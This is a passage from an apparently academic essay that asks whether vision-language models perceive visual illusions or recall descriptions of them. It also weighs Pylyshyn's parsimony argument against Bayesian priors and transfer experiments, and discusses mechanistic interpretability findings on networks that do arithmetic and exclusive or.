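The effect of thinking gives some support to the explanation by recall. On the neutral question, Haiku's D for the Müller-Lyer lines was 0.47 without thinking and 0.84 with it. For colour contrast, in which a patch's surroundings alter its apparent colour, D rose from 0.00 to 1.00. The pictures were the same in both conditions, so if an early stage of image processing had produced the illusion, it should have appeared without thinking. Thinking probably helped Haiku recall what people report, though it might also have helped Haiku make better use of the picture. Sonnet scored 1.00 on both illusions without thinking, so its results don't help decide between the two explanations.

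Some failures are hard to explain on either account. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal lines look unequal because they lie between converging rails. It is almost as famous as the Müller-Lyer illusion, but Sonnet's answers showed no consistent bias towards either line. The drawings may be partly responsible, since Watanabe did not test them on people. When Shinozaki and colleagues showed participants a Ponzo figure they had drawn, only 28.9 per cent saw a difference in length.

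### When the two lines really differ

Watanabe argues that the models could perceive the relevant differences, because they usually detected when one line was 10 per cent longer. However, only the control images contained such differences. The lines in the illusion images were always equal, so a model could also have answered correctly about their actual lengths by recognising the figure and recalling that its lines are equal.

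Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested the missing case by altering 27 illusions so that the correct answer changed, for example by making one Müller-Lyer line longer while keeping the arrowheads. They also made plain versions of both the original and the altered images, without the parts that cause the illusion. For each image, a model had to answer two opposite questions, such as whether the lines were the same and whether they were different, and it succeeded only if both answers were right. The table gives the percentage of successes for five of the 15 models, all of them older than Watanabe's.

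| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Plain original | Plain altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 |

R is the change in accuracy between the original and altered illusions, divided by the change between the plain versions. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 on the plain images, so R is 87.3 / 44.3, or 1.97. The alteration was hard for GPT-5 to detect even in the plain images, and the familiar figure made it much harder. Sun and colleagues conclude that memory overrides vision in GPT-5, that the two compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and that the Qwen models are mainly limited by weak vision.

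The conclusion about GPT-5 is well supported. The one about Opus is more speculative, because an R near 1 means only that the alteration hurt the model's performance about as much with the arrowheads as without them. A low R is ambiguous too. Claude Haiku 4.5 coped fairly well with both kinds of altered images, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-3B could hardly detect the differences even in plain images.

Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and judge only from the picture raised its accuracy on the altered images of size illusions from 2.0 to 66.0 per cent, so the model could detect many of the differences it had been missing. But the same instruction lowered its accuracy on the original illusions from 98.4 to 14.1 per cent. Sun and colleagues describe this as an all-or-nothing switch from recalling to looking.

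In the control images, GPT-5 was still right about every plain pair of equal lines or shapes under the same instruction, so it had not simply started to call everything different. It went wrong on equal pairs when arrowheads or other misleading parts were present. A model whose vision was subject to the illusion would make the same errors, and its knowledge of the figure would normally hide them. But GPT-5 may have taken the instruction as a request to say how the picture looks.

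Sun and colleagues also removed the central circles from the Ebbinghaus illusion and kept only the surrounding ones. GPT-5 still gave the familiar answer that the two central circles were the same size, but the Claude models did not. A similar test that kept only the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion is less informative, because a model could reasonably compare the gaps where the lines had been.

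Removing the misleading surroundings can help. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, edited many of the pictures in this way and reached 90.48 per cent accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 on a mixture of original and altered illusions. They also used tailored prompts and took a majority vote over five answers, so the accuracy cannot be attributed to the editing alone.

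### Looking for the effect inside the network

The models in these tests generally have an image encoder, which turns the picture into activations, and a language decoder, which processes those activations together with the text. An illusion that arises in the encoder would be closer to a perceptual effect. Recall would more probably happen in the decoder.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang studied a related conflict between picture and memory in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They used pairs of pictures from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the 197 normal pictures but only six of the edited ones. It usually gave the familiar number for both pictures in a pair.

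Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model had registered the extra leg by training small networks, called *probes*, to read the count from the activations at each decoder layer. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a reliable probe at a middle layer favoured the true number. Probes at later layers favoured the familiar number again.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also ran the model on a normal picture and replaced its activations at the last word position with those from the edited picture. Doing this in the middle layers hardly changed the answer. From layer 27 of 36, it shifted the answer noticeably towards the edited count, and most of that jump came from layer 27's attention module. The decoder therefore often contained the right number before it produced the wrong answer.

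Memory does not always determine the answer in the late layers of the network. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) showed three other models pictures of things like a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are. In LLaVA-Next, the remembered colour gained strength in the middle and late layers, but the colour in the picture often overtook it at the end. Adding a suitable pattern to the activations changed 92.5 per cent of colour answers from the remembered colour to the one in the picture. Here too the outcome depended on the decoder, and *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports the same dependence for pictures altered to fool a model.

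None of these three studies used classical illusions. Ranka and Chopra (2026) did so in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, but they tested models that remove noise from pictures. Their main model had learned only from photographs of churches, yet it responded differently to two physically identical patches whose surroundings make them look different to people. Switching off 140 of the channels that carried this difference reduced it in a nearby layer by 43.8 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for random sets of channels. But when Ranka and Chopra inserted the illusion's activations into the processing of an ordinary picture, the finished picture did not measurably change, which suggests that a network can represent an illusion internally without the illusion affecting its output.

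In other image models, a visual bias does reach the output. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) studied BEiT, which fills in missing parts of pictures. When they covered the notch in dart-shaped figures, BEiT tended to fill it in, turning the dart into a solid triangle. People similarly tend to see bulging shapes as objects. Reducing the output of one small attention component in the first layer to 30 per cent made BEiT leave the notch open. BEiT does not answer questions in text, so it was not repeating a description of what people see.

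### A model that has never read about illusions

Pylyshyn's inference from persistence to a built-in constraint can fail for a vision-language model. Persistence shows that the stated fact did not replace whatever produced the answer about appearance. If that answer came from remembered descriptions of the figure, it depended on stored information. The stated fact would still give no reason to revise it, because "the lines are equal" and "this one looks longer" are both true.

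Illusions can arise without any such descriptions. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained networks only to estimate how much light surfaces reflect in artificial scenes. The networks made errors matching several human illusions. *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy* reports that a more recent network is also susceptible to lightness illusions. A vision-language model's image encoder could have learned similar biases, but these results do not show that the model's answers depend on them.

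The best control would be to train two copies of a model on the same data, but with all text and pictures about illusions removed for one copy. That copy would still learn the difference between "is" and "looks" from ordinary sentences, such as those about sticks that look bent in water. Researchers could then give both copies Watanabe's questions. If only the copy with the full data gave illusory answers after being told the truth, remembered descriptions would be the likely source. If both did so equally, such answers would not require those descriptions. The experiment would be expensive, and finding every passage that mentions an illusion would be hard.

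In an easier experiment, researchers could train a probe to read the length of plain lines from an existing model's image encoder, then apply it to the Müller-Lyer figure. If the probe gave a greater length for the line with spreading fins, that would suggest a distortion before any language processing, as long as the probe was not counting the fins as part of the line. Ranka and Chopra's result shows that an internal illusion may have no effect on the output, so the researchers would then have to remove the distortion and check whether the model's answer about how long the lines look changed.

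If the answer did change, its persistence after correction would be much more like the human case. It would also count against the idea that the model works out how the lines look from everything it has been told. The distortion could still come either from a stored assumption about scenes that the encoder uses or from connections that merely respond as if that assumption were true.

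## Third test: which explanation is simpler, and which explains more?

Stored knowledge and a built-in constraint can lead to exactly the same percepts, and Pylyshyn grants that they make the same predictions about what people see in the display of moving dots. He thinks that the constraint is then the better explanation because it assumes less. Spelled out, his argument has five steps:

1. Words such as "knowledge", "belief" and "inference" improve an explanation when they capture generalisations that a description of the mechanism would miss.
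2. They would do this for vision if its principles were also available outside vision, or if the principles gave way to new information.
3. Neither is the case.
4. So the hypothesis that vision uses knowledge captures no further generalisations.
5. When a simpler hypothesis with a less powerful mechanism explains just as much, it is the one to accept.

An everyday case shows what such a generalisation is. A woman may go to the door because she hears a key in the lock, sees a car in the drive or reads a text message. These signals have almost nothing in common physically, so a description of her nerve cells would give three unrelated explanations of why she goes to the door. But each signal makes her believe that her husband is home, and that belief explains all three cases.

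For the last step, Pylyshyn appeals to two maxims. Occam's Razor is the rule that an explanation should assume no more than it needs. Morgan's Canon, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s, is the rule that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental ability when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Morgan had watched his dog learn to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog hit on the movement by accident and gradually got better at it, though the finished skill looked like understanding.

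The Canon suits the dispute about vision better than the Razor because it concerns how powerful mechanisms are rather than how many parts they have. Although Marr and Poggio's stereo network has many links and Rock's rule about size and distance fits on one line, the network is the lower mechanism because it can only match dots.

Pylyshyn notes that Kanizsa had made the same argument in 1985 and that Rock explicitly endorsed it in 1983, in the book that presents vision as a kind of problem solving. So the two sides agree on the principle but disagree about whether wiring explains as much. For displays like Rock's sliding rectangle, nobody had described a circuit in enough detail to tell.

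The argument also overlooks that an assumption could unify facts within vision, because its first two tests concern only what passes between vision and the rest of the mind. Suppose one assumption about light underlay people's judgements of shape, lightness and which way a shadow falls. Citing it would explain three things at once, just as citing the woman's belief does, even if people could use the assumption only for seeing.

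### Three things to count

Whether stored knowledge is the simpler hypothesis depends on what one counts. The oldest theories are the simplest if one counts kinds of mechanism. According to Hatfield, Helmholtz held that perception uses the same cognitive mechanisms as ordinary reasoning and science. People can already think, so a theory that explains seeing as a kind of thinking needs no new mechanisms. Rock and the British psychologist Richard Gregory gave vision its own inferential mechanisms, and so lost the simplicity that made the older theory attractive.

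Rock had good reason to accept this added complexity, since a separate visual system explains why illusions persist. His account and Pylyshyn's are equally complex in this respect, because both posit ordinary reasoning plus a separate visual system. They differ only in how powerful that system is.

Pylyshyn's account seems simpler if we count stored items, because his constraints need none, whereas a complete prior would be enormous. If a picture has 100 patches and the surface in each can have one of ten slopes, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible surfaces, each needing its own probability. *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (Maloney and Zhang, 2010) cites an estimate from Maloney's *Statistical Decision Theory and Biological Vision* that even one simple task of judging shape from shading involves too many states of the world for anyone to learn their probabilities or for a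 brain to represent them.

They avoid this problem by supposing that the visual system has only a rough prior. For the shaded disc it could be very rough, because a system that picks the more probable scene will choose "bump" whether it gives light from above a probability of 0.9 or 0.51. The exact number matters when the system has to weigh it against other information. If hollows are four times as common as bumps, a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9:4 in favour of a bump, while 0.7 gives odds of 12:7 in favour of a hollow.

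Stored items can also save space. A system that has to handle ten priors and ten levels of image blur needs 100 entries if it uses a table with a separate answer for each combination. If it stores the priors and the levels of blur separately, with a rule for combining them, it needs 20 entries and the rule.

Finally, one can count the facts that an explanation leaves unexplained. If separate circuits handle shape and lightness, exposure to the same sunlight throughout evolution and each person's life explains why both work as though light came from roughly above. Their rough agreement is then not a coincidence, and it needs no common assumption. Orlandi thinks this sort of explanation makes the assumptions unnecessary altogether.

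### Does the environment make the assumption idle?

Orlandi uses the shaded disc in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* to argue that priors do much less than Bayesian theorists suppose. The usual explanation starts with two hypotheses, a bump lit from above and a hollow lit from below, and uses the prior to choose between them. But infinitely many scenes could have produced the image, so something must already have narrowed them to these two, which is the problem the prior was meant to solve.

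According to Orlandi, priors cannot explain how the visual system narrows the possible scenes to a bump or a hollow. The assumption that light comes from above is too general to single these out. More specific priors, about faces, colours or horizontal structure, would help only if the visual system already knew which of them was relevant. Orlandi concludes that the incoming light itself narrows the options, because in our world this pattern of shading often comes from a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. If the pattern can reduce an infinity of scenes to two, Orlandi asks why it can't reduce them to one, since such patterns come from bumps more often than from hollows. Orlandi therefore wants vision scientists to concentrate on measuring which patterns of light go with which things in the environment, an approach known as *natural scene statistics*.

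Rescorla also used his comparison with a planet, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, to argue that an explanation can be good even if it leaves one of its causes, such as the force on the planet, unexplained. Orlandi accepts this in general but denies that it helps here. Bayesian theorists set out to explain how vision gets from many possibilities to one, but they begin with an unexplained short list. For Orlandi, this is like explaining acceleration by something much like it under a different name.

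Orlandi is right about the short list. In the worked example of the disc, the four scenes were given, and no prior produced them. But that doesn't show that the prior has no role once the list exists. The bump and the hollow produce identical images, so nothing in the image favours the bump. Bumps have been the more frequent cause in the past, but this can affect what someone sees now only through something in that person. Training can change that something while the image stays the same, as it did for the people whom Adams and her colleagues trained by touch.

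Orlandi can call it a wired-in bias. Rescorla adds that the environment must have shaped it through some psychological process, and predicts that this process will also turn out to be inference. The finding that people learned less about light when they had more evidence does not particularly support that prediction.

The environment can explain why two circuits agree, but it less easily explains why training on discs also changed how folded cards looked. If shape and lightness had separate circuits, each tuned by its own history, the cards should have looked the same as before.

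### Making parsimony into an experiment

Researchers often support Bayesian theories by showing that people perform about as well as an ideal Bayesian observer could. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that this is necessary but weak evidence. They describe a process that is little like Bayesian inference and still combines visual cues almost perfectly. Weisswange, Rothkopf and colleagues (2011) similarly found that a program that learned from rewards alone, without any model of its surroundings, came to weight each cue by its reliability, as a Bayesian observer would.

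Maloney and Zhang write that "there are many ways to be excellent". They mention two tasks in which animals did nearly as well as an optimal procedure, but a very simple rule would have done nearly as well too. Morgan would have preferred the simpler explanation, that the animals were following such a rule.

Maloney and Mamassian therefore propose a stronger test, based on *transfer*. A system that stores a prior separately from everything else should be able to use it at once in a combination it has never practised, whereas a system that has merely learned which answer to give in each situation should need new practice for each new one.

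In the shaded disc example, the probability of a bump was 0.9 when the probability of light from above was 0.9 and bumps and hollows were equally common. Suppose that training lowers the probability of light from above to 0.2. The product for a bump lit from above becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the product for a hollow lit from below becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The probability of a bump is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2.

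The next example is a card with a horizontal fold that points at the viewer, so that the upper half faces upwards and the lower half downwards. Both halves send the same amount of light to the eye, but one is a darker grey. If the light comes from above, the upper half receives more of it and must be the darker one. If the light comes from below, the lower half must be. With no other reason to prefer either half, the probability that the upper half is darker equals the probability that the light comes from above.

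The table shows what should happen if people train only on the disc in the top row.

| Task | Before training | After it, with one stored prior | After it, with a separate answer for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc bright at the top: is it a bump? | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Disc bright at the bottom: is it a bump? | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Folded card: is the upper half darker? | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Disc bright at the top, where hollows are nine times as common: is it a bump? | 50% | 3% | 50% |

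In the last row, the new prior combines with a second one that training did not change. The product for a bump is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 and the product for a hollow is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the probability of a bump is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 3 per cent.

The two systems gave identical answers before training, so Pylyshyn's argument would have favoured the simpler one. After training on a single task, they differ on the other three. If people's answers matched the middle column, one change would explain all four results, whereas a theory with separate circuits would have to explain each result individually. Pylyshyn says that explanations that appeal to knowledge must capture this kind of generalisation.

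### A prior that stays put

A separate prior should also stay the same when only the quality of the evidence changes. Beierholm, Quartz and Shams (2009), in *Bayesian priors are encoded independently from likelihoods in human multisensory perception*, tested this with 20 students, one of whom they later excluded. In two sessions a week apart, the students saw a small striped patch, heard a burst of noise through headphones, or both, for about a thirtieth of a second. The patch and the noise could each be at any of five positions, from 10 degrees left of centre to 10 degrees right, and the students reported where each had been. When there was no sound, they placed the patch correctly 90 per cent of the time in the first session, when it was clear, and 40 per cent in the second, when it was much fainter.

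Beierholm and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model with four adjustable numbers to each session's answers.

| What the number stands for | Clear patch | Faint patch |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of vision | 2.12° | 11.71° |
| Uncertainty of hearing | 8.76° | 7.95° |
| Prior: how far from the centre things tend to be | 11.55° | 13.12° |
| Prior: probability that sight and sound have one source | 0.24 | 0.25 |

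Only the uncertainty of vision changed significantly. The model's estimate of where a silent patch is shows how much difference this makes. If vision signals position x, the estimate is

x × P² / (P² + V²),

where P is the spread of the prior and V is the uncertainty of vision. A clear patch that seems to be at 10 degrees gets an estimate of 9.7 degrees, and a faint one gets 5.6 degrees. The answers move almost halfway to the centre, although the expectation behind them has barely changed.

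The researchers also swapped the priors between sessions. The model accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the faint session's answers with that session's own priors, and 74 per cent with the clear session's priors. For the clear session's answers, the swap reduced the figure from 97 to 95 per cent. The researchers conclude that the brain encodes priors separately from the evidence.

The experiment would almost certainly have detected a large change in the priors, but had only a little better than an even chance of detecting a moderate one. A more basic difficulty is that everyone has spent years locating both clear and faint things. A big enough table of learned responses, with entries for good and bad viewing conditions, could give the same answers and make the prior look constant. To rule this out, experimenters need a combination that is new to people.

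### New combinations

In a 2014 study, Sato and Kording taught people where a target tended to appear, using a precise cue and a vague one. They then changed how widely the target's positions varied and let people practise with only one of the cues. When the other cue returned, without any feedback, people immediately relied on it to a different degree than before. In *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (2020), Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues describe this as evidence that people had represented probabilities rather than just learned a table of responses.

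Kiryakova and colleagues then tried a harder version. People moved a net across a screen to catch a hidden octopus, guided by eight dots representing its tentacles. A white octopus appeared on one side of the screen and a black one on the other, and one stayed closer to its usual spot than the other did. After each attempt, people saw the octopus's true position, so they could learn its habits.

An ideal observer would choose a position between the middle of the dots and the octopus's usual spot. The share of trust that the dots deserve is

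P² / (P² + D²),

where P is the spread of the octopus's positions and D is the uncertainty of the dots. If P is 2, the dots deserve a weight of 0.8 when D is 1 and 0.5 when D is 2. Someone who has practised only with these two and now meets dots with a D of 4 should give them a weight of 0.2 straight away. Someone who has memorised a weight for each kind of dots has nothing to go by.

The 26 people in the first experiment practised for 900 trials with tightly grouped and moderately scattered dots before widely scattered ones appeared. They gave the new dots slightly less weight than the moderately scattered ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.103). That counts against a stored prior that people can combine with anything. If they were instead filling in a table, the weight should have fallen with further practice, but it did not.

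In the second experiment, 12 new people received an extra hint that one octopus tends to stay in a particular area while the other moves around quite a bit. This time people gave the new dots significantly less weight (p = 0.034), and a direct comparison of the experiments confirmed that the hint made a difference. Both groups still trusted scattered dots far more than an ideal observer would, and so did a third group that had all three kinds of dots from the start. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) also trained people to find hidden targets, and likewise report that knowledge transferred less well than it ideally should.

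These tasks are quite different from early vision. People had as long as they liked to place the net, and a single sentence changed what they did, which is typical of judgement. Still, people's guesses in the first experiment when there were no dots were spread out almost exactly as the true positions were, which shows that they had learned the octopuses' habits well. Yet they did not transfer this knowledge reliably, so an assumption in vision that fails to transfer may nevertheless be stored.

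### What transfer would establish

For the assumption about light, people's results lie between the last two columns of the table. Training on discs changed how folded cards looked, as a single prior predicts, but not how people searched for an odd disc among many. Kobayashi and colleagues found no correlation between the light directions that each person assumes for shape and for lightness, whereas Adams (2007), in *A common light-prior for visual search, shape, and reflectance judgments*, found one. The visual system may therefore have an assumption that some tasks share and others don't. That gives the hypothesis of stored knowledge a modest advantage over a separate circuit for every task. Pylyshyn overlooks this advantage because he considers only generalisations that reach beyond vision.

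Pylyshyn could answer that some tasks share a circuit, so retuning it changes them all. Neuroscientists who speak of priors in the brain often have something like this in mind. For example, *Explaining the Effect of Likelihood Manipulation and Prior through a Neural Network* (Ursino, Cuppini and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of seeing and hearing to study how priors could reside in *synapses*, the connections between nerve cells. A prior of this kind could pass the transfer test without any part of the system using it as a premise. Transfer is good evidence for a causal common factor, and so for tacit knowledge, but Rock also needed evidence that the system uses that knowledge as a premise.

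The last row of the table would be harder to explain with a shared circuit. To get from 50 to 3 per cent, the new assumption about light has to reach another task and also combine in the right proportion with how common hollows are. A circuit might happen to do this for one such pair. But if people's percepts kept matching the calculation for pairs they had never encountered, the simplest description of the circuit would be that it multiplies probabilities, and Morgan's Canon would no longer favour a mechanism that does less.

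## Reading the mechanisms of trained networks

Morgan's Canon helps people choose between mechanisms they cannot see. In a trained network, researchers can look for the mechanism itself. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they search for the circuit behind an answer and try to state in ordinary terms what it computes. If the answer is sensible, they may want to conclude that the network knows the principle behind it. They can best examine that conclusion in a small network that they understand almost completely.

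### Addition on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines a one-layer transformer that had learned to add modulo 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, much as five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest.

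The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call such a late improvement *grokking*. Memorising the training sums could not explain it, so Nanda and colleagues examined the weights to find out how the network added.

They found that it gives each number a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock. It represents the position by the cosine and sine of an angle, and it combines two positions according to two standard identities:

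cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The two numbers are a and b, and w is the angle between one number and the next. On a clock, w is 30 degrees. In the sum 9 + 5, the angle for 9 is 270 degrees, which has cosine 0 and sine −1, and the angle for 5 is 150 degrees, which has cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first identity gives the cosine of the combined angle, 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second gives its sine, (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

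The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

In the clock example, the answer 2 gets the maximum score of 1. The neighbouring answer 3 gets 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

If all 113 numbers sat in order around one circle, neighbours would be about three degrees apart, and an answer wrong by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids these near-ties by using five circles. Adding one moves the position by 14/113 of a full turn on one circle and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer wrong by one scores about −2.

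The identity is visible in the trained weights. For the circle with steps of 14/113, the output layer combines the activations of the units before it into approximately

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are, so the expression is close to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)). Nobody programmed trigonometry into the network.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network to test their account. They measured its *loss*, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions in the activations that carry the cosines and sines of the sum raised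 the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) works out mathematically how training produces such waves from random starting weights.

### What does this network know?

The network contains some encoded knowledge. Its first layer has a table with a row for each number, and the network retrieves the row for 57 whenever 57 appears in a sum. Later activations stand for the sum, so Rock could describe the two positions as premises and the sum as a conclusion. But no activation stands for the identity, or for the fact that the numbers start again after 112. The network conforms to both because of how its weights combine the positions. Pylyshyn says that early vision computes with representations according to principles it does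 not represent, and he could say the same of this network.

These descriptions agree about every weight and activation. They would conflict only if the rule itself had to be represented, as Rock insisted for vision, and the network doesn't meet that standard.

The network fairly clearly qualifies as having tacit knowledge of modular addition. Each of the five circles contributes to every sum, so all the answers depend on the same mechanism. Davies's other conditions also hold, because the inputs represent numbers and share the wave-like form to which the circuit responds.

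Early in its training, the network did not meet this standard. For about 1,400 passes it memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes the circuit gradually formed, though the scores on both the training sums and the unseen ones barely changed. Then the memorised answers faded, because the training procedure constantly pushes weights towards zero and the circuit needed less weight than the memorised answers did. So the network gave the same answers to the training sums early and late, first from memorised cases, like one of Evans's two speakers, and then from a shared mechanism, like the other. Beckmann and Queloz call the later state "principled understanding", in which a circuit that connects many facts has replaced a collection of memorised ones.

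### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and their circuits look less orderly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models, including Llama3-8B and GPT-J. They ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activations of one component with those from a different problem. If the answer changed, the component mattered. The components they found this way accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 units, or 1.5 per cent, accounted for most of that layer's contribution.

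Many of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers slightly more likely. One unit in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range more likely. Some others respond when the first number is even. Several of these small effects can combine to single out one answer. For example, if one unit boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts answers that end in 8, and a third boosts answers from 140 to 165, only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, is boosted by all three. Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition in a similar way, combining a rough estimate with a separate last digit.

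Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the important units to a rule of this kind. When they switched off all the units for one rule, accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covers, and by less on other problems. The model's mistakes also fit this account. When it answered wrongly, there was no shortage of applicable rules, but their combined push towards the right answer was somewhat weaker. By Davies's standard, such a model tacitly knows many narrow rules about ranges and remainders, but it only conforms to the rule for subtraction, and not always.

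*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized language models trained on general text add using the clock method. The models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the field as divided between researchers who find algorithms and researchers who find heuristics.

Both camps have studied GPT-J, and they may disagree partly because they look at it in different levels of detail. Suppose one of its units follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers. On its own, the unit looks like a rule that favours certain last digits, but a group of such units could carry out the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues counted a unit as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60 per cent, and they admit that they looked for patterns people would recognise. A unit that is part of a wave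 could easily meet that threshold. But a repeating wave would not explain a unit that responds only to results between 150 and 180, so narrow rules probably exist as well. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) finds narrow rules in another task and allows that they may coexist with exact calculation in the same model.

### Information that is present but unused

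Researchers' probes can pick up information that the rest of a network doesn't use. Similarly, a person standing beside a coin sorter could learn to tell which coin had dropped from the sound it made. The sorter doesn't use that sound, so muffling it by lining the track with felt wouldn't change how the coins are sorted.

The same difficulty arises in studying brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, although only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. The article sets out principles for inferring mechanisms from such observations. One is to separate information that a system merely represents from information that its computation uses.

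Arithmetic offers a strict test, because anyone can work out what should happen if a carried digit changes. In 2,345 + 1,432, nothing carries from the units to the tens, and the answer is 3,777. If an experimenter made a model proceed as if there had been a carry, only the tens digit should change, going up by one to give 3,787. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried this kind of change on Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Probes could recover the carries from the activations of both the finished model and a version from an early stage of post-training.

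Changing the carries was much harder. Pushing the activations along the direction the probes had found did not work reliably. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap between two problems produced the predicted answer in 1.6 per cent of 64 cases for the early version and 12.5 per cent for the finished one. Replacing whole activations just before the relevant step never produced it in another 64 cases. The model may still use the carries, but store them in a more complicated form than the methods assume or use them somewhere that Dalton did not try. The failures do show that finding the carries with a probe doesn't establish how the model uses them.

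There was better evidence that the finished model used carries it had written down. Dalton let models continue a piece of written reasoning while blocking their access to parts of it. Blocking only the sentence that applied a carry did little more harm than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one that had worked out the carry disrupted the relevant digit more often than blocking a random pair. It also disrupted other digits, so the model lost more than the carry. A written carry is about as close as a language model comes to the vending machine's table, since the model writes it down at one step and can read it at the next.

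### From having an effect to having a role

Even a successful intervention can make a component look more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the birds' singing, though birds that had permanently lost the region recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed the circuits that the region feeds. In language models, when researchers remove some attention components, later ones partly make up for the loss, so the removed components can look less important than they were.

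Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To show what it does, researchers must state the operation they think it performs and predict which quantities will change, by how much, and which will stay the same.

Suppose researchers find activations in an image model that seem to represent the direction of the light on a shaded disc. If changing these activations alters the model's judgements of shape, they affect those judgements, but they could just make the model favour "bump". If they do represent the direction of the light, changing them to indicate light from one side should make the model answer "bump" more often for some discs and less often for others, as calculated earlier for human observers, whereas a general preference for "bump" would affect all the discs the same way. Finding the predicted changes in judgements of lightness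 too would strengthen the case for a shared state.

### Several circuits for one network

Even when a circuit passes all these checks, another researcher may find a different one in the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often this can happen, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

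A machine can compute exclusive or in several ways. It can check that at least one input is on and that the two inputs are not both on. It can also check for "the first without the second" and for "the second without the first", and accept either. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that could do the task without the rest. They found 85 that did it perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent accounts of what each one's units computed. Then they started from two candidate procedures and looked for units whose activations behaved like a procedure's intermediate steps, even after the researchers swapped activations between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of accounts that the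 first method found rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

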